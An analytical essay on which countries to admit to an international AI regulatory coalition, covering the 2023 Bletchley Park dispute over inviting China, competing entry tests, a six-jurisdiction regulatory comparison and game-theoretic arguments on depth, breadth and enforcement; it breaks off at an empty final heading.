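# Which countries belong in an AI regulatory coalition: the "similar approach" criterion and its trade-offs

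## The membership question and how it arose

An AI regulatory coalition is a group of states that cooperates on rules, testing or warnings for artificial intelligence. It may be based on a treaty, or it may be a network of public agencies, a series of summits or an informal pact. Its founders must decide which countries to admit. Under the similar-approach criterion, a state can join only if it regulates AI, or intends to, in broadly the same way as the members. Supporters expect members of such a group to agree on more and trust each other more. Critics argue that the dangers of AI cross borders, and that a coalition that lacks a major AI-developing country leaves much of the danger unaddressed.

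The choice became a public dispute in 2023, when the United Kingdom was preparing the first major global summit on AI safety and had to decide whether to invite China.

### The quarrel over Bletchley Park

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, the day of a visit to the White House. In its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government promised a meeting of "key countries" and stressed work with "likeminded allies", but did not say who would attend. A month later, MPs asked Sunak whether the summit might lead to a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear activities and includes China and Russia as members. Sunak answered that any such body was a long way off, and that "talking this through with like-minded countries seems a sensible step". Many readers took this to mean that only like-minded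 countries would be invited. The Financial Times later wrote that the summit was "initially described as including only" such countries.

By August, however, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that Britain was keen to invite China and that Japan had told Britain it would not support this. *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023), an article in the Chinese state-run paper Global Times, said Japan thought it too early to bring China into top-level talks because the G7, the club of seven large advanced democracies, had not yet reached some consensus of its own. One alternative under discussion was a separate meeting for G7 leaders only. Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, also mentioned objections from the United States and the European Union, but it was repeating an unnamed report, so the evidence for those objections is weaker than for Japan's.

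On 31 August, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*. It wanted summit invitations to go to "as wide a range of countries as possible". It also wanted a separate forum for like-minded countries "who share liberal, democratic values", to protect each other against states and others hostile to those values. The committee apparently saw the two as compatible because the summit was for building a common understanding of AI, while the forum was for national security. Another MP, Darren Jones, proposed a "club of the most advanced AI nations" modelled on the G7 but including China (UKTN, 2023).

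The government invited China in September. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, a Reuters story, reported Foreign Secretary James Cleverly's argument that Britain could not keep its own public safe while excluding a leading AI nation. The invitation came just after news that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, and while part of Sunak's own party was in revolt over engagement with Beijing. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden defended the decision, telling the Financial Times, "I don't think we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China." In late October, LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) reported his confirmation that China had accepted.

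The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and China signed a declaration with the other governments present. Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants for the second day, but China said that it had attended a ministerial meeting that day. A British spokesperson would not comment. Some people had told Sunak not to invite China, and others had told him that China would never agree to anything. Sunak told reporters that both groups were wrong (Reuters, 2023).

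Air Street Press favored a like-minded meeting, arguing that China writes AI rules mainly to keep political control and has a record of trying to bend international bodies to its own ends. It thought it reckless to add a determined adversary to the discussion when democracies had not yet agreed on what they wanted to govern. Bradford (2023), a legal scholar, raised another objection, that with China attending, the summit could no longer discuss governments' use of AI to watch their own citizens.

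The case for inviting China rested on the kind of risk the summit was about. Huw Roberts, writing in Hüsch and colleagues' *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, accepted that like-minded countries could go on governing many uses of AI in forums without China. But he thought this would fail for the most dangerous systems. If Western developers stop their models from helping with a biological weapon and Chinese developers do not, anyone who can use a Chinese model can still get the information. Participants in a workshop behind GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* added that Bletchley could be the only chance to involve China, because the G7 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, would leave it out by default and the United Nations might struggle to make progress.

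### What governments want partners for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and those about to surpass them. The governments at Bletchley defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as Computer Weekly reported. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) follows an earlier paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues in reserving the term for models that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A highly capable model that could do little harm would meet the Bletchley definition but not this one. Under both definitions, the models that qualify change over time. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, observed that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A list of the states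 that a coalition cannot do without will become outdated in the same way.

Three dangers make governments look for partners. The first is misuse, where someone deliberately uses a system to cause harm. Ho and colleagues give as examples dangerous chemicals and cyberweapons that search code for weaknesses and threaten critical infrastructure. The second is accidents, where a system fails and causes harm nobody intended. The damage grows as people give such systems more consequential work. The third is loss of control, where a system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop or correct it. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth warned of AI that could become "a force beyond our control or understanding". Two months later the British government picked him to chair its AI taskforce.

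A government can pass domestic laws against all three. Ho and colleagues doubt that these are enough even within its own territory, because people can reach AI products across borders and the effects of misuse and accidents cross them too. They also see competition as a problem, because AI brings large geopolitical benefits and a state that fears falling behind has a reason to regulate less.

What partners can do about it ranges from the nearly painless to the very hard:

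1. Share science. Governments pool research on what models can do and how they go wrong. Nobody has to change a law. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links public bodies that study and test advanced models, names research among its priorities.
2. Test models jointly. The same network plans joint exercises and the sharing of results from national evaluations "as appropriate", a phrase that leaves each member free to hold things back.
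3. Warn of incidents. A warning is most useful early, which is also when it may expose a weakness that nobody has yet fixed in a member's own company or network.
4. Set common standards. Members have to agree on what counts as safe and then apply it at home. International standard-setting is slow, and frontier AI is not.
5. Limit development. Members stop their own companies from training or releasing certain models, or control the chips and data that go into them.
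6. Enforce. Somebody checks whether members keep their word, and something happens if they do not.

The list is ordered roughly by how much secrecy, legal freedom and commercial advantage a member has to give up, though a frank warning about a security hole could require giving up more than a vague standard would. Enforcement also varies. Ho and colleagues describe a range from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, through outside reviews of national rules, as in the Financial Action Task Force's work against money laundering, to inspections of large data centres, modelled on nuclear inspections. They expect consensus to get harder as monitoring gets more intrusive. The quarrel of 2023 seems oddly fierce given that it concerned a two-day meeting, which is at the easy end of the list.

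### Depth, breadth and coverage

Arguments about membership often conflate an agreement's depth, breadth and coverage. Depth is how much the agreement changes what its members would otherwise do. Breadth is the number of member states. Coverage is the share of the relevant risk, or of frontier activity, that falls under the agreement.

In a building of twenty flats, almost all the noise comes from two drummers who play until midnight. If the other eighteen households pledge to be silent after ten o'clock, the pledge has great breadth, because it includes eighteen of the twenty flats. But it has almost no depth, because those households were already asleep by ten, and almost no coverage, because the drummers have not signed. If only the two drummers promise to stop at ten, breadth falls to two flats in twenty, but coverage is nearly complete and the change in behaviour is large.

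Frontier AI development is concentrated in a few countries. In a 2023 press release, the UK government ranked the United Kingdom third in AI, behind the United States and China. By that ranking, a summit without China could have included nearly every other country and still lacked one of the top two.

An agreement can also include many countries but require little of them. In September 2026 all members of the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, backed a set of American-led principles on AI, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The principles favour existing regulators over new ones, and rules aimed at demonstrated harms over rules aimed at hypothetical risks. A government that had no plans for a new regulator could sign without changing course, and large differences over oversight and safety remained.

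The trade-off is usually described as one between depth and breadth. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen AI agreements and institutions, including WAICO, which China proposed in 2025 as open to any sovereign state. They write that like-minded communities accept "a smaller membership as the price of cohesion", while open institutions accept thin shared norms in exchange for breadth. This describes the two philosophies fairly but omits coverage, and breadth alone is a poor guide to how much risk a membership rule leaves outside. On their scale of breadth, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body, the G7's AI process scores 0.30 and the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, scores 0.33. The scores are almost the same, although the G7 includes the United States and ASEAN includes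 neither of the two leading AI powers.

### Where "similar approach" comes from

In the June 2023 announcement, British ministers described a "shared approach" as something the summit should help countries develop, not as a condition for attending. They called the guests "like-minded", a term with a longer history and a different meaning. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, found that the European Union's use of the term for its own alliance on "human-centric" AI narrowed cooperation to countries with a similar adherence to fundamental rights and values. The Commons committee meant much the same by it. Neither the EU's usage nor the committee's depends on what a country's AI law requires.

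The closest statement of the criterion comes from Heikkilä, who spoke for the European Commission in Science|Business' *EU/US divergence in data protection holds lessons for global regulation*. Heikkilä called a Brazilian AI bill "very similar to our approach", saw similarities in a Canadian one, and said that with like-minded countries "it is easier to take a step forward first", in the hope of gathering momentum afterwards. Heikkilä was describing where to begin and did not propose a rule for excluding countries. Much AI diplomacy does begin this way. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a pattern in which a few like-minded countries launch an initiative and then add others case by case. It is less certain that momentum follows. Ho and colleagues think that clubs of aligned countries decide more easily but may find it harder to enlist other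 countries later.

Guey and colleagues sorted their fifteen cases by how members get in: tests of shared values, tests of capability, regional membership, openness to all, and a looser label of "club". They had no category for similarity of regulation. "Similar approach" is therefore best read as a description from policy debate, not a legal term, and people who use it may mean quite different things.

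In 2023, the governments that usually count as like-minded did not regulate AI alike. The European Union was negotiating a binding law with tiers of risk and outright bans. The United Kingdom had five non-statutory principles, which it left existing regulators to interpret, and the United States had a non-binding blueprint. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that China had already developed detailed regulations. If the only test had been whether a state had AI rules in place, China would have qualified more readily than the United Kingdom, the summit's host. Air Street Press objected to the purpose of China's rules, which required AI-generated content to reflect "Socialist Core Values", and to the government behind them.

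## Entry tests and what "similar approach" measures

Air Street Press was objecting to China's political system, not to differences between China's rules and those of other countries. Governments often confuse such criteria when they screen candidates for a coalition. They can ask whether a state regulates AI in a similar way, shares their political values, has AI capability worth including, or is geopolitically aligned with them. They can also admit any state that is willing to sign. Each test requires different evidence and can be manipulated in different ways.

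### Values tests

A values test requires a candidate to commit to things like democracy and human rights. The best-documented one belongs to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which fourteen countries and the European Union launched in 2020 to promote responsible AI. In their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they promised to support AI that respects human rights and "our shared democratic values", and referred to the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI for the details. The recommendation's five principles are inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. Few governments would publicly oppose any of these. All 38 OECD members, ten other states and the EU have adopted the principles, according to *Global AI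 Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study from the think tank Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi).

At first, a country applied to GPAI with a letter from a minister or ambassador. A committee assessed the letter, and GPAI's Council could then admit the country by a two-thirds vote. GPAI's *Membership and Observers* (2021), a guide for the assessors, defined "like-mindedness" as alignment with the OECD recommendation. It suggested external measures, including Freedom House's score for political freedom, two indices of democracy and an index of AI surveillance, but set no minimum score for any of them.

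GPAI joined forces with the OECD in 2024, and its membership conditions are now slightly different. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a new member must "meet and sustain" three conditions: adherence to the OECD recommendation, a proactive role in responsible AI grounded in human rights, and the capacity to nominate knowledgeable experts. It also pays €20,000 a year. Existing members now decide by consensus, so a single government can block a candidate that would have been admitted under the two-thirds rule.

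GPAI's members are the EU and 46 countries, including Saudi Arabia, which Freedom House rates "not free". China is not a member, but this does not show that anyone rejected it. The Saudi case shows how flexible a values test can be, since the candidate adheres to a non-binding text and describes its own policies, and the members decide how closely to examine the candidate.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, has a values test with more legal weight. In 2024 it adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, which requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In the preamble, the Council of Europe (2024) looks forward to cooperation with "other States that share the same values". How a state shows that it shares these values depends on whether it took part in the negotiations.

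The Council's members can sign the treaty, as can eleven non-member states that helped draft it, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel. Any other state needs an invitation, which the Council can issue only once the treaty is in force and every party agrees. The Council's staff first consult all member states, including those that have not joined the treaty (Council of Europe, 2025). An invitation lapses after five years. The treaty does not list what a candidate's AI law must contain, so the parties decide by unanimous agreement what counts as "the same values".

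South Korea is a democracy with a binding AI law, but it cannot sign the treaty because it did not take part in the drafting. The United States, which has no general federal AI law, signed on the first day. South Korea also cannot be invited to join until the treaty enters into force. That requires five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and by October 2026 only the EU had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

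### Capability, alliances and open membership

Under a capability test, a state qualifies by hosting frontier developers, computing power or relevant expertise. Much of this can be counted, which makes the test look more objective than it is. In its 2021 guide, GPAI asked applicants for five years of government spending on AI research, their AI patents and the number of advanced degrees awarded. But a country can file many trivial patents. A state can pass a test of computing power by hosting an enormous data centre whose foreign owner takes no instructions from it about which models to train there. The bar can also be very low. Luxembourg and Malta both meet GPAI's current condition about experts, which is a capability test of a sort.

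With a demanding threshold, though, this test tracks coverage more closely than the others do. The United States and China would both pass it. It doesn't measure how a state treats its citizens or what the state would do with information from other members, so a coalition that shares secrets would hardly want to use it alone.

Under a geopolitical test, a state qualifies if it sides with the leading members. Governments seldom write this test down. The leading members judge alignment privately and can present the result as a judgment about something else. Hoxtell's interviews on the Council of Europe negotiations provide a partial example. American officials under President Biden wanted like-minded democracies to agree on how states should use AI, and the treaty could also serve as a tool in the contest with rivals such as China. A candidate can pass such a test by helping on matters unrelated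 to AI, such as military bases or votes at the United Nations.

Open membership admits any sovereign state willing to sign, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a state. Gutner (2024), reviewing the political scientist Christina Davis's book *Discriminatory Clubs*, notes that even universal organisations discriminate on this point, with Taiwan and Palestine as the main examples. Leaving Taiwan out of an AI coalition would be awkward, because its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. Founders can also admit members freely and keep control through the voting rules or the budget. WAICO, the organisation China has proposed, would have no values test, but Guey and colleagues found that who would pay and who would decide was still undefined in June 2026.

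The similar-approach criterion is the hardest of the five to illustrate because none of these bodies has fully written it down. GPAI's 2021 guide comes about as close as any. In it, GPAI asked each applicant to name its laws or policies in four areas, using up to 150 words for each: surveillance and online content, privacy, open government, and digital security. That is enough space to show that a law exists, but not whether anyone enforces it.

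A serious test of similarity would require someone to compare the laws and decide which features matter. A candidate country could respond by copying the terms of a member's law, such as risk tiers and impact assessments, while leaving its regulator without staff. Stating an intention to regulate is even easier. Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. It won the election but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The promise could still have been enough for Britain to qualify under a criterion that also admits states that intend to regulate in a similar way.

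### Do values tests go with particular priorities?

Guey and colleagues also scored what each of their fifteen agreements and institutions emphasises. They gave each body 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of seven families of principles, and combined five of these into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index ranges from −2 to +3. A negative score means that a body leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means that it leans towards sovereignty and development. A body scores zero if it gives full weight to both development and safety and none to the other three, or if it mentions none of the five.

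| How members get in | Orientation scores |
|---|---|
| Shared values | GPAI −1.0; network of AI safety institutes −1.0; G7 Hiroshima process −1.5; Council of Europe treaty −1.5 |
| Capability | OECD principles −1.0 |
| Region | EU AI Act −2.0; ASEAN guide 0.0; African Union strategy +1.5 |
| Club | Bletchley summit −1.0; Seoul summit −0.5; BRICS statement +2.0 |
| Open to all | UN dialogue and scientific panel 0.0; UNESCO recommendation +1.0; China's 2023 initiative +1.5; WAICO +2.0 |

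Guey and colleagues conclude that bodies with a values test tend to emphasise rights and safety, while open bodies are readier to put sovereignty and development first. The four bodies with a values test all score below zero and average −1.25, while the four open ones average about +1.1. But two of the open bodies are China's 2023 initiative and WAICO, which is meant to turn that initiative into an organisation, so they are hardly independent observations. The other two average +0.5.

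The pattern is also weaker in the other direction. The EU AI Act, which Guey and colleagues class as regional, has the lowest score. Bletchley, which included China, scores the same as GPAI. So a body can concentrate on rights and safety without a values test. Because the index adds rights and safety together, we cannot tell which of them a body emphasises. This matters a lot for a coalition on frontier AI, since China has signed a declaration on the safety of advanced models but seems much less likely to sign a strong text on surveillance and free speech.

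Some of the coding is open to dispute. Guey and colleagues file the OECD principles under capability, although GPAI uses them to measure shared values. Counting openness as a positive may also build in part of the result, if a body earns points for advertising that it is open. The scores are the researchers' own judgments based on public documents. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether other coders would reach the same scores, and they have released the data so that others can check. They also take WAICO's position from a founding statement, while several of the other bodies have negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. The study is useful for comparing what institutions profess, but it cannot show who would pass a test of regulatory similarity.

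### Six governments, four features

How similar two countries' approaches look depends on how closely they are compared. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) grouped Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU together because they shared risk-based, "human-centric" models rooted in rights and democratic values. China was the outlier because it defines AI risk more in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. Sixteen months later, Hoxtell divided that group, describing the United States and the United Kingdom as favouring a "light" approach that puts growth and national security first, the EU as concentrating on managing risk and protecting rights, and Canada as somewhere between, with India and Brazil. American policy had changed in the meantime, but the two accounts also compare different things.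 Chatham House mostly compared principles, and even in 2024 it noted that the four governments defined levels of risk differently and placed different duties on developers.

The table below instead compares duties under the main instruments in force during 2026. The entries for the EU, California and South Korea include thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

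| | Binding force | Duties before release | Rules specific to frontier models | Grounding in individual rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act (2024), with large fines | Risk assessment and testing for the largest models; conformity checks for high-risk uses, phased in later | Yes, normally from 10²⁵ operations | Strong: protecting fundamental rights is a stated aim |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law; principles for existing regulators | None in general; developers submit models for government testing voluntarily | No | Indirect, through human rights and data protection law |
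| United States | No general federal AI law; some states have binding laws | California: publish a transparency report by the time of release | California: from 10²⁶ operations | Weak in frontier rules; some protection through civil rights and privacy law |
| Japan | AI promotion law (2025), without fines | None in general | No | Moderate: the government can study cases of harm to people's rights and give guidance |
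| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force January 2026), with small fines | Advance checks on whether a system is "high-impact"; risk management | Yes, for models above a compute threshold | Moderate: effects on basic rights help to define "high-impact" |
| China | Binding measures on generative AI (2023) and other services | Security assessment and algorithm filing for public services able to influence opinion | No | Limited: privacy and anti-discrimination rules, alongside "core socialist values" |

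If a coalition required binding national rules with penalties, the EU, South Korea and China would qualify, but the United Kingdom, Japan and, at federal level, the United States would not. Requiring duties before release would give the same result, except that California's law would count in the United States' favour if the coalition considered state laws.

If the coalition requires rules written specifically for frontier models, China no longer qualifies, because its measures depend on whether a service reaches the public and can sway opinion, not on how capable the model is. The EU and South Korea still qualify, and the United States' place again depends on California. California matters here because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

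A test of individual rights produces a more familiar list. The EU passes easily. South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom pass on a fairly generous reading, and perhaps the United States does too, if its general civil rights law counts as well as its AI rules. China would struggle to pass because, although its 2021 data protection law gives people some rights over automated decisions, those rights are far more useful against companies than against the state.

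Of the six, only the EU and South Korea have all four features. China meets the tests for binding force and duties before release. The United States meets neither at the national level, and meets the test for frontier rules only through its states. A strict similar-approach coalition built on the European model would therefore include only the EU and South Korea from this list, and would exclude the two leading AI powers, the United States and China.

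The "similar approach" criterion measures how close a candidate's approach is to the founders', whichever model the founders choose. If they chose a light touch, with voluntary testing and no new regulator, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan would form the core and the EU would fail the test.

California creates a further problem because the federal government would be the one joining the coalition. It cannot easily promise that a state will keep a law, especially one it dislikes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Council of Europe treaty has a clause for federal countries that binds the central government. Where provisions fall under state powers, the central government must recommend them to its states but does not have to make the states comply. A similar-approach coalition could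 copy this clause, but it would then be admitting a country based on laws that the country's federal government does not control.

Two laws can also match in form but differ greatly in practice. China and the EU both require some checking before release. Chinese assessors look largely at what a service says, including whether it produces content the government forbids. The EU's duties for the largest models concern dangers such as help with weapons or loss of control. A European regulator that received a Chinese assessment would learn little about whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. The British testing institute cannot force a company to submit its model, but its results would probably be more useful to that regulator. Chatham House recommended looking for "functional equivalence" between countries' ways of managing risk, which here would mean asking whether two sets of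 checks catch the same dangers. That seems a better question than whether the statutes look alike, though it is much harder to answer by reading them.

Agreement on values does not ensure similar regulation either. Parties to the Council of Europe treaty must address the risks from private companies, but each chooses how. The Dutch Treaty Database lists three declarations of that choice so far. The EU will apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act, Norway will apply the principles and obligations themselves, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which leaves its approach open.

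### Alliances behind technical criteria

With this many features to choose from, coalition members can easily pick the one that lets in their friends, and research on other international organisations suggests that they would. In *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), Davis argues that organisations work as clubs, in which members care who else belongs as well as what the newcomer can contribute. In *Who Joins the Club?* (2025), a summary of the book, Davis writes that accession rules are often vague on purpose, and that allies get in faster and on easier terms while rivals face more conditions. *Members Only*, an interview by Genieser, illustrates the contrast with golf clubs, which have hidden rules and sponsors, and soccer teams, which pick players on performance.

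The main statistical evidence comes from *The forces of attraction* (Davis and Pratt, 2020), which covers 231 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014. Davis and Pratt excluded organisations that anyone can join and, for regional bodies, states from other regions, leaving cases where the members had a real choice. They measured geopolitical alignment by alliances and similarity of voting at the United Nations, and used trade between a candidate and the existing members as a proxy for the ordinary economic reasons to cooperate.

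Alignment predicted membership even after they accounted for trade. They then used a finite mixture model, a statistical method that treats the decisions as a mix of two kinds, one driven by security ties and one by trade, and estimates the share of each. Security ties drove an estimated 44 percent of the decisions. This held for organisations whose official business was economic, where one might expect alliances to matter least.

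Their examples include Türkiye, which became a founding member of the OECD in 1961 although it had little to contribute to economic coordination. The United States urged other members of the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, to admit Japan without making it remove substantial trade barriers. It later backed South Korea's entry to the OECD despite Korean reservations about opening its financial system. In each case, members relaxed economic standards for an ally. Davis and Wilf (2017) similarly concluded in *Joining the Club* that political ties shaped both which countries applied to the GATT and its successor and which ones got in.

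It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. The 44 percent is large but less than half, and the rival explanation in the model is trade, not similarity of regulation. Allies often have similar legal systems, so some of what looks like favouritism towards allies may be a preference for partners whose rules are easy to work with. Gutner points out that Davis's final chapter is more cautious than the opening and treats alignment as one prominent criterion among others. As a counterexample, Gutner cites the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2015 with 57 members, including the United Kingdom, Germany, France and India, none of them aligned with China on security. The bank has since approved 110 members. The United States and Japan stayed out, as Davis's theory would predict, but the theory does not explain why so many others joined.

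Still, the criterion for AI is vague, and Davis thinks vagueness is what lets geopolitics influence admission decisions. An EU-led coalition could admit the United Kingdom by stressing shared principles and refuse China by stressing individual rights, and both decisions would sound technical. Candidates would have some protection if members had to publish the features that count, and the threshold for each, before anyone applied, but Davis finds that few organisations constrain themselves this way.

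### When a member changes its policy

Entry tests assess a state on the day it applies, but AI policy can change much faster than a country's membership of international bodies. In October 2023, for example, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the US federal government, and in September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe treaty. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2026) considers it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify the treaty under his administration, and warns that other states may follow the United States and avoid it too.

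A similar-approach coalition founded in 2024 could therefore have admitted the United States based on a presidential order, only for the US to drop that approach a few months later. Hoxtell's account of the treaty talks suggests that American negotiators knew they had little domestic law behind them. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI at all, and the negotiators did not want to get ahead of it, so they pressed for high-level principles and for limiting the treaty to public bodies.

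Statutes survive changes of government better than executive orders do. South Korea's parliament passed its AI law in December 2024, voters elected a president from the rival party six months later, and the law took effect on schedule in January 2026, though with a grace period of at least a year before any fines. A coalition that wanted stable membership could count only legislation, which would make the criterion more reliable but exclude more countries, starting with the United Kingdom. Even legislation can be weakened without an election. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which other countries would have been measuring themselves against.

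Existing bodies have few means of responding when a member moves away from the shared approach. GPAI's members must "sustain" the conditions of entry, but the published list of conditions includes no procedure for removing a member that fails to do so. Each party to the Council of Europe treaty must report on what it has done to implement the treaty, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The other parties can restrict a state's participation if the Council of Europe has expelled it, or broken off relations with it, over serious violations of the Council's basic values. That power would not apply to a government that remained democratic but repealed its AI rules. The other parties could raise the matter at a meeting and try to negotiate.

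According to Davis, international organisations rarely expel members, and members rarely leave voluntarily. Members also have less leverage over a state once it has joined, because they can no longer offer admission as a reward. So a coalition that took the similar-approach criterion seriously would have to decide in advance what to do if an election changed a member's approach. Automatic suspension would be consistent, but a change of president could then suddenly remove the country with the most frontier developers, and the next change might bring it back. If the coalition took no action, the criterion would apply only to new applicants, and a country rejected for weak rules could fairly object that a member with none still had a vote.

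## How a shared regulatory philosophy can deepen agreement

A coalition might put up with these problems if states that regulate alike could agree on much more than a mixed group could. Supporters of restricted membership expect this for four reasons:

1. States with similar preferences can all accept a stricter standard.
2. States that use the same legal concepts spend less effort turning a common rule into national law.
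3. States that trust each other can share sensitive results from tests of AI models.
4. Members can punish a state that breaks its promises by excluding it from the benefits.

Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Five states and one standard

Suppose five states want a common rule for frontier AI, with strictness measured from 0 to 10. The strictest rules they would sign score 8, 7, 7, 4 and 2. Because all five must consent, the rule can be no stricter than 2, the lowest of these limits.

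| Members | Their limits | Strictest standard all accept |
|---|---|---|
| First three states | 8, 7, 7 | 7 |
| First four states | 8, 7, 7, 4 | 4 |
| All five states | 8, 7, 7, 4, 2 | 2 |

Adding the fourth state lowers the standard by three points, and adding the fifth lowers it by two more. Even the group of three has to compromise, because one of its members would have accepted 8.

The example assumes that all members follow one standard, that no state can pay another to accept a stricter one, and that no state gets an exemption. If each state could commit to its own limit, the five would promise 8, 7, 7, 4 and 2, and the two laxer states could join without weakening anyone else's rules. If side payments were allowed, the first three states might offer the fourth advanced chips to accept 7. If the fifth state were exempt, the other four could stay at 4.

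Political scientists have examined the assumption of a single standard more closely than any other. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that this assumption produces the whole trade-off between breadth and depth. In Gilligan's model, states bargain over separate targets for something that harms their neighbours, such as pollution. In one numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among all five cuts the total to about 2.2. If the four cleaner states leave out the big polluter, the total is about 3.5, and the four also cut their own emissions by less, because they can no longer get a cut from the fifth state in exchange for bigger cuts of their own.

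The model makes inclusion look easier than it is because it assumes that if any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round and bargaining starts again. A state therefore cannot stay out while the others go ahead, a limitation Gilligan acknowledges. In the numerical example, the fifth state would be better off outside a treaty among the other four, because it would benefit from their cuts without making any itself.

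Governments in a coalition could each set their own level of strictness for many AI rules. One member might require outside testing of every model above a modest size, while another requires it only for the largest models. But members can compare the results of joint tests only if they all run the same test. Rules for protecting shared secrets are even harder to vary, because a leak by one member exposes everyone. The trade-off between deep agreement and broad membership is therefore likely to be worse for sharing secrets than for setting national safety rules.

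Tailoring agreements to each state also has drawbacks. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement offers all states the same terms, whatever their compliance costs, and so gives some states more incentive than they need. Separate bilateral agreements fit each state better but require more negotiation. Five states would need ten bilateral agreements to connect every pair, and twenty states would need 190.

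### The cost of translating rules

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, assume that setting up and joining an institution takes time and resources. Governments must learn about the problem, each other and the likely effects of different arrangements. More participants slow negotiations, and uncertainty makes it harder to write an agreement that covers every contingency.

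States with common legal concepts should find it easier to write a common rule. The EU and California both set thresholds for training compute, so officials can see at once that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold and below California's. They cannot convert either threshold into China's test of whether a service offered to the public can influence opinion. To write a common rule with China, they would first have to agree on what to regulate.

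This saving is probably the smallest of the four benefits. Governments with very different legal systems write treaties on trade and aviation, and they can define new terms for a new agreement. Shared vocabulary can also mislead negotiators. China and the EU could agree to require a "risk assessment" before release and only later find that they meant different things by the term.

### What a test result can give away

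A pass or fail result from a safety test reveals little that someone could misuse, but it is also not very useful to another government. A useful report on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has to include what the testers asked, how they got around the model's safeguards and how much the model then helped them. Until the developer fixes the weakness, anyone who obtains the report can try the same method.

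Test results can also show a foreign intelligence service how good a country's best models are at finding weaknesses in computer networks. If the test questions leak, developers can train their models to do well on them, which ruins the test for everyone. Koremenos and colleagues observe that states are reluctant to reveal information that could make them more vulnerable, and detailed test results fit that description.

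The danger grows with the number of recipients, even if all are friendly. Suppose each member has a 5 percent chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 14 percent in a group of three and about 40 percent in a group of ten. If one member is a rival that intends to exploit the results, the chance of misuse is much higher.

This is a good argument for sharing the most sensitive results with only a few governments, but it has little to do with whether those governments regulate AI in a similar way. A state could copy the EU's AI Act word for word and still have ministries that foreign spies can easily infiltrate. The United States and the United Kingdom have shared intelligence since the Second World War, through many changes of government and regulatory approach. For this purpose, a candidate's security practices and record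 of keeping secrets matter more than its AI law.

### Punishing a member by excluding it

Deeper agreements are harder to enforce. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate this in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* with two countries that each start with 100 percent tariffs. A treaty to cut the tariffs by 5 percent is stable if each country would respond to cheating with two periods of high tariffs. As the promised cut gets larger, the benefits of the treaty grow, but the temptation to cheat grows faster, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of permanent high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

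An AI coalition could punish a cheating member by cutting it off from the test results, warnings and technology that members share. Suppose a state values each year's benefits at 95 percent of the previous year's. It would lose a little under two years' worth of benefits from a two-year suspension, and nineteen years' worth from permanent expulsion. The threat of such losses would deter a good deal of cheating, but perhaps not a secret training run that a government expected to give it a decisive military lead.

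Expelling a state that cheats has an advantage over abandoning the agreement, because the members that kept their promises can go on cooperating. If one of three states cheats, the other two could retaliate by dropping their own restraints, but they would also hurt each other. But exclusion works only for benefits that members can withhold. A coalition can stop sending test results to an expelled state, but that state still benefits if the coalition has made a worldwide accident less likely.

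### Three conjectures about membership

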